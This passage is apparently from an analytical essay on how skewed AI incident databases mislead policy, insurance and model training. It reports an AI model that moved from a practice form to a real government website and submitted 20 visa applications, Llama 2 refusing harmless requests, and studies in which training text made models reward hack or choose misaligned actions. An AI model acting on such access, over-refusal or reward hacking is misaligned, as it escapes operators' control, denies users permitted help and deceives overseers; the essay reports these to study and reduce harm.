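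An estimate from the AIID and the OECD monitor is therefore more useful as a rough minimum than as a total, if the analyst has matched the entries carefully and both lists use the same definition of harm. Two lists drawn from separate sources, such as news reports and hospital records, would be better. A third list would let the analyst test whether some pairs of lists overlap more than they should, but it would not help if all three depended on the same publicity.

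Adding more lists can't account for harms that had no chance of appearing on any of them. A tenant who doesn't know that a model flagged her can't complain about it to a reporter, lawyer or regulator. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and company data for harms that are too private or diffuse for incident reports. In the housing office, an auditor could select 200 terminated subsidies at random and check what part the flag played in each, whether or not the tenant had complained.

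## How a skewed record can mislead policy and model training

Policymakers and insurers mostly use the totals from incident databases, while developers use the entries to build risk tools, tests and filters. Both groups can easily lose track of which entries are allegations, and both inherit the distortions that lawsuits and news coverage produce.

### How one count travels

The AIID recorded 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Stanford University's annual review of AI, lists the rise among its main findings. The previous edition, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), reported the 233 as a record, 56.4 percent above 2023. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) charts that edition's figures. A United Nations University page cites the rise to 362 under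 a heading about trust "not keeping pace" with AI's test scores.

Stanford HAI warns that the database leans towards English-language media and high-visibility incidents, but UNU's sentence about the rise omits this. The same UNU paragraph also merges the results of two separate tests of AI models.

The increase from 233 to 362 is 55 percent, but without a matching figure for exposure, it doesn't show that AI became more dangerous to use.

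In a survey from the same Stanford HAI report, the share of organisations that reported an AI incident was 8 percent in both years, but among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 percent. So AI incidents may have become more frequent at the affected companies without spreading to a larger share of companies. The survey is only a partial check on the AIID's trend and can't confirm it, because business leaders are unlikely to know about most of the deepfakes and scams that fill the database.

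Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, attributes a surge in incidents to wider use of AI, then suggests that current approaches to prevention "may be falling short". If wider use explains the surge, prevention may be as effective per use as it was before. Her conclusion could still be right if the goal is to limit total harm, which can grow even if each use becomes safer.

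Policymakers need to know whether exposure or harm per use has changed. Mengesha and colleagues argue that growth in exposure calls for limits on deployment or access, while growth in harm per use calls for work on the cause of the harm.

### What insurers can learn from incidents

Insurers need more than a count of incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives the basic formula for expected loss as severity × probability × usage, and notes that public incident databases rarely, if ever, include exact dollar costs. These databases don't record usage either.

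Insurance reports still use incident counts to show that the danger is growing. Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* (2026) describes a report by the broker WTW that cites annual incident growth of about 50 percent from 2022 to 2024, the same rate that TIME reported from AIID figures. According to Insurance Journal's *Emerging Risks to Watch* (2026), the data company Verisk found that about 77 percent of the AI incidents reported in 2025 could have had some insurance impact. That figure describes incidents that had already become public, so it doesn't show what share of companies using AI will make a claim.

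Lawsuit counts can also mislead when growth is measured from a small base. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) reports that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew 978 percent from 2021 to 2025. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so there was little to sue over in 2021. Growth from 9 lawsuits to 97 would give the same percentage.

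Lawyers' influence on the record is less of a problem for a liability insurer than for a regulator, because a harm that nobody sues over costs the insurer nothing. But the insurer still lacks the number of insured companies that were not sued and the amounts that the others paid.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which proposes a model for insuring AI agents, uses the record more carefully. It takes categories of harm and evidence of reporting bias from incident databases, but doesn't use the databases to estimate how often losses occur.

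*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, proposes a US federal incident database modeled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It argues that the database would supply the missing data on how often losses occur and how large they are. Voluntary reports alone can't supply that data. NASA, which runs the aviation system, warns that the number of reports about a problem doesn't show how common the problem is.

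### The 80 percent ransomware figure

A widely repeated statistic shows how an unsupported label can become a finding. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) attributed 80.83 percent of recorded ransomware attacks to groups that used AI. Two of the four researchers were affiliated with the MIT Sloan School of Management, and the other two worked at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

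The percentage comes from dividing 2,272 attacks by 2,811. The working paper's own tables show where both numbers came from:

| Attackers | Attacks in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Eight groups counted as AI-enabled | 2,272 |
| Play and Medusa, two other groups | 539 |
| Total | 2,811 |

The researchers counted every attack by the eight groups as an AI attack, without checking whether each one involved AI. If a group had used AI to write one ransom note in ten, all ten attacks would have counted as AI attacks.

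The total is also wrong. The paper presents 2,811 as the number of all recorded ransomware events, but it is exactly the sum of events for ten groups. Elsewhere, the paper lists all ten, including Play and Medusa, as associated with AI, which would make the AI-associated share 100 percent.

Some of the evidence for the labels was also poor. For Akira, which carried out 314 of the attacks, the researchers cited a web page whose title predicted that the group would launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, but that prediction isn't evidence of what the group did in 2024.

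The claim grew stronger as people repeated it. One sentence in the paper attributes the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", while its executive summary states that AI "drives" 80 percent of them. In September, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025), an article on a security news site, stated that AI had powered the attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical".

MIT Sloan withdrew the paper that autumn after security researchers criticised it, and replaced it with a note saying it was being updated. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the ransomware groups, called the findings "almost complete nonsense". He pointed out that the paper described Emotet as AI-driven, though he said that malware had been gone for years. Michael Siegel, a co-author, said the paper's main points were that the use of AI in ransomware was increasing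 and that someone should find a way to measure it.

The mistake could change what organisations spend money on. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes a post in which Beaumont wrote that companies that respond to attacks mostly find stolen passwords and unpatched devices. A hospital that believed the 80 percent figure might buy AI-based defences before fixing either problem. But the withdrawal doesn't show that the true share was close to zero, and it is even weaker evidence about 2026, when AI agents broke into real companies during tests.

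### Which harms look common

Incident shares can also distort priorities. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the harms in 869 AIID incidents with the risks that researchers describe and the risks that developers describe in model cards, the documents that accompany AI models on Hugging Face. Malicious use accounted for 22 percent of the incidents, but 17 percent of researchers' risks and 4 percent of developers'. Rao and colleagues concluded that both groups had blind spots about malicious use and misinformation, and that misinformation was more frequent and serious than either group envisioned.

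Social, economic and environmental harms showed the opposite pattern, making up 4 percent of incidents but 18 percent of researchers' risks. Rao and colleagues reasonably explained this gap by noting that such harms develop slowly and attract less news coverage, rather than concluding that researchers worry too much. But they did not make the corresponding correction for scams and deepfakes, which can look more common than they are because they attract heavy coverage.

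For example, if a database records 30 percent of 100 scams but 5 percent of 900 unfair administrative decisions, scams will make up 40 percent of its entries but only 10 percent of the actual harms.

The labels may have widened the gap further. People categorised the researchers' risks by hand, while OpenAI's model GPT-4o categorised the incidents. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o against the hand-made labels, it matched 83 percent of them. Among the risks it labelled differently, it put 32 in malicious use and 26 in misinformation, more than in any other category. If the test covered all 967 risks in the collection, each of these groups is about 3 percent of the total. The gaps between incidents and researchers' risks were only about 5 percentage points for malicious use and 7 for misinformation, so GPT-4o's tendency to choose these categories could explain part of both gaps, though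 it presumably also moved some risks out of them. Rao and colleagues argue that many of the disagreements weren't errors, because the categories overlap.

The developers' figures include many duplicates. Of the 64,116 model cards with a risk section, 96 percent had one that exactly duplicated another card's. Rao and colleagues removed the duplicate sections for their catalogue but kept repeated risks in the comparison, so a risk that one developer described and hundreds of others copied was counted hundreds of times.

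Missing information can also look like safety. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a "Negligible" rating for a kind of harm in the MIT AI Incident Tracker can mean that the reports mention no harm of that kind. For example, a news story about a wrongful arrest may not mention the person's mental health. An analyst who averages the ratings for psychological harm will treat that omission as evidence that the person was fine.

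Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm "correlates only weakly" with how capable a model is. She bases this on the many incidents that involve simple, single-purpose systems. Companies have used such systems for longer and in more places, so a count can't show which type is more dangerous per use. An archive of past incidents also can't contain a disaster that only a future model could cause. She checked her categories on a random sample of 200 AIID incidents, but that sample has the same skew as the database.

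Her main contribution is using incidents to identify six ways that AI leads to harm, including misuse, attacks on AI systems and failures of human oversight. This finding doesn't depend on how often each occurs, because a single well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of harm can happen.

### Acting on weak evidence

Governments shouldn't always wait for better data before they act. Bommasani and colleagues argue that AI policy should draw on modeling, simulations, adversarial testing and historical experience as well as observed harms. They also point out that early choices about a technology can be hard to reverse. Their argument is strongest for harms that would be severe and permanent, because waiting for a record of such harms means letting them happen.

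To estimate the harm from waiting for better evidence, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a chatbot update is contributing to 20 deaths a month, and a good study would take six months. Waiting for the study would lead to 12 expected deaths (0.1 × 20 × 6). Restoring the previous version during the study would avoid those deaths with little downside for users.

Suspending the chatbot altogether would also avoid the expected 12 deaths. But if the chatbot prevents 5 deaths a month by persuading people to get help, a six-month suspension would lead to 30 other deaths. The same weak evidence therefore supports restoring the old version but not suspending the chatbot.

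In general, weak evidence suits measures that are cheap, reversible or likely to produce better evidence:

| Evidence | Measures it can usually support |
|---|---|
| One well-documented event | Preserving logs, investigating, fixing the fault, testing other systems for it |
| A pattern in unverified reports | Warnings, temporary reporting duties, a study with a comparison group |
| A reliable rate of harm | Safety standards, insurance prices, lasting restrictions |

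A very severe threat can justify a more burdensome measure earlier, preferably one with an expiry date. Publicly blaming a named company is different because a later correction may not undo the damage.

US agencies have recently recommended several measures of the first kind. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes voluntary federal guidance from October 2026 on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The agencies ask developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, look for root causes and strengthen controls before a system resumes work. The guidance also covers near misses and counts an agent's serious breach of its operator's controls as an incident even if nobody outside the company is affected.

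In one of Hoefer's examples, Anthropic asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and eventually submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. Anthropic's admission establishes that a model can move from a practice task to a live website without being told to, which is a good reason to block such access during tests. A single case doesn't show how often models do this, and the 20 applications are not independent failures, because one model submitted them all.

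### Risk tools built from incidents

Developers also use incident records when they assess new products. *RiskRAG* (2025) describes a tool that helps developers write the risk section of a model card. It retrieves risks from similar models' cards and from the AIID, matches them to possible uses with a language model, and ranks them partly by whether they have led to recorded incidents.

The ranking could lead developers to neglect risks that the news hasn't covered. If no journalist has covered a credit model that penalises certain postcodes, the tool would rank that risk lower and developers would test for it less, making them less likely to find evidence that might raise its rank. This is an inference from how the tool works rather than a measured effect.

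*RiskLens* (2026) describes a tool that finds past incidents relevant to a new product for its developers to consider in their risk assessment. A skewed record can mislead developers who take a short list of results as a sign that the product is safe. Skew does less damage if they use the results only as a source of ideas, because an unusual incident can still reveal a danger they had missed.

### A filter's false alarms

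Companies also train classifiers, models that sort text into categories, to detect harmful conversations. Harmful conversations are rare, so developers often collect extra examples of them and train on equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones.

Suppose half the conversations in a filter's training and test data are harmful, but only 0.1 percent of real conversations are. In both settings, the filter catches 95 percent of harmful conversations and passes 95 percent of harmless ones. The table shows the results for a million conversations.

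| | Test data | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 500,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful conversations flagged | 475,000 | 950 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 25,000 | 49,950 |
| Share of flags that are false alarms | 5% | 98% |

Most flags are wrong when the thing being detected is rare, as with detectors of AI-written text. The filter would have to flag about 0.1 percent of harmless conversations, instead of 5 percent, for half of its flags to be right.

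Developers can correct the filter's scores if they know how common harm is in real use. They convert each score to odds and multiply it by the odds of harm in real use divided by the odds in training, a ratio of about 0.001 here. A score of 95 percent is odds of 19 to 1, which the correction reduces to 0.019 to 1, or a probability of about 2 percent. A score would have to be about 99.9 percent to mean an even chance of harm in real use. Raising the threshold to that level would reduce false alarms, but the filter would miss more harmful conversations.

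The choice of harmless training examples matters as much as the threshold. Incident databases contain almost no ordinary conversations, so developers have to get these examples elsewhere. If they use recipes and homework questions, the filter may learn to flag any mention of suicide. It would do well on the test data but flag messages from nurses, novelists and people looking for help.

Experiments on over-refusal, in which a model rejects harmless requests, support part of this argument. In 2023, Federico Bianchi and colleagues found that adding a few hundred safety examples to the training data made Llama models much safer, but adding too many made them refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. That year, Paul Röttger and colleagues tested models on safe questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Meta's Llama 2, now long out of date, fully refused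 38 percent of them, though other models of the time refused far fewer.

Better data and testing can reduce the problem. In early 2025 Anthropic described filters meant to block requests for help with dangerous weapons. The first version refused too many harmless requests. A later version, trained on both harmful and harmless synthetic examples, increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points on a sample of real traffic.

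These experiments show that the mix of training examples can cause over-refusal. None of them used incident records, though, and nobody seems to have measured how much over-refusal comes from a skewed incident database.

### Text about misbehaving AI

Incident reports might also affect models less directly. Language models learn from online text, and some researchers worry that a model trained on stories about dangerous AI could learn to behave like the AI in them.

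One experiment suggests that a skewed record can mislead model training. In January 2025, Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on invented documents that described the company's model Claude as prone to reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The models became somewhat more likely to reward hack, even though the documents did not demonstrate how to do it. Further training of the kind companies normally use removed the most severe behaviour.

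In January 2026, Cameron Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, on different amounts of text about AI behaviour. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate from 45 to 9 percent. Later training weakened the effects but did not remove them.

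These results apply only loosely to incident records. The researchers wrote documents for their experiments and increased their share of the training data. If the AIID's roughly 6,000 reports averaged 1,300 tokens (word fragments) each, they would total about 8 million tokens, less than one part in a million of a 10-trillion-token training set. News sites carry many more copies of the same stories, but many AI incidents involve people misusing AI rather than AI systems pursuing their own goals.

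A likelier problem is that a model learns an allegation as fact and repeats it. Suppose hundreds of articles report a lawsuit claiming that a company's chatbot caused a death, and only a few report that a court later rejected the claim. A model trained on them might tell users that the chatbot caused the death. This, too, is an inference. In a test described by Stanford HAI, newer models were 95 percent accurate on questions about other people's false beliefs, which is some reassurance. But the test stated the belief in the question, so it doesn't show whether a model can correctly attribute a claim it saw only in training.

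### Making the data safer to use

Developers and researchers can start to reduce these problems by keeping the evidence grade for each claim, so that an allegation doesn't become a plain "yes" in a spreadsheet. Which grade matters depends on how they will use the records. To teach a filter to recognise dangerous advice, a developer needs a genuine chat log and a sound judgment of the advice, but not proof that the advice caused a death. A researcher studying deaths also needs evidence of causation.

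Duplicate reports matter as much for testing a model as for counting incidents. Suppose a developer randomly puts 80 percent of the AIID's reports in the training set and the rest in the test set. If an incident has four reports, which is roughly the average, a test report about it has a 99 percent chance (1 − 0.2³) of sharing that incident with at least one training report. A model could then score well by memorising incidents instead of recognising new ones. The developer should keep all reports about an incident in the same set.

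Researchers can also weight incidents to correct for differences in use and reporting. In the earlier comparison, where a database recorded 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 harms and 10 of a credit model's 1,000, each chatbot incident should count as 10 harms and each credit incident as 100. But one false credit entry would then add 100 harms to the estimate. Weighting also can't correct for harms with no entries. Since researchers seldom know the true totals, publishing the results under several plausible weights is more honest than choosing one.

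A developer training a filter for harmful replies could use ordinary conversations as controls. For each harmful conversation about suicide, the developer could add several harmless ones on the same subject, from the same month and model version. The filter would then have to learn what makes a reply harmful, not just which topics appear in the news. The developer would still need to correct the filter's scores for how rare harm is in real use.

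The final test should use data gathered in a different way. For a chatbot filter, that could be the same kind of clinician-graded random sample that would help measure rates of harm. The sample would have to be large, because at a rate of 0.1 percent, 10,000 conversations would contain only about 10 harmful ones. User reports would help find what automated monitoring misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 percent of incidents.
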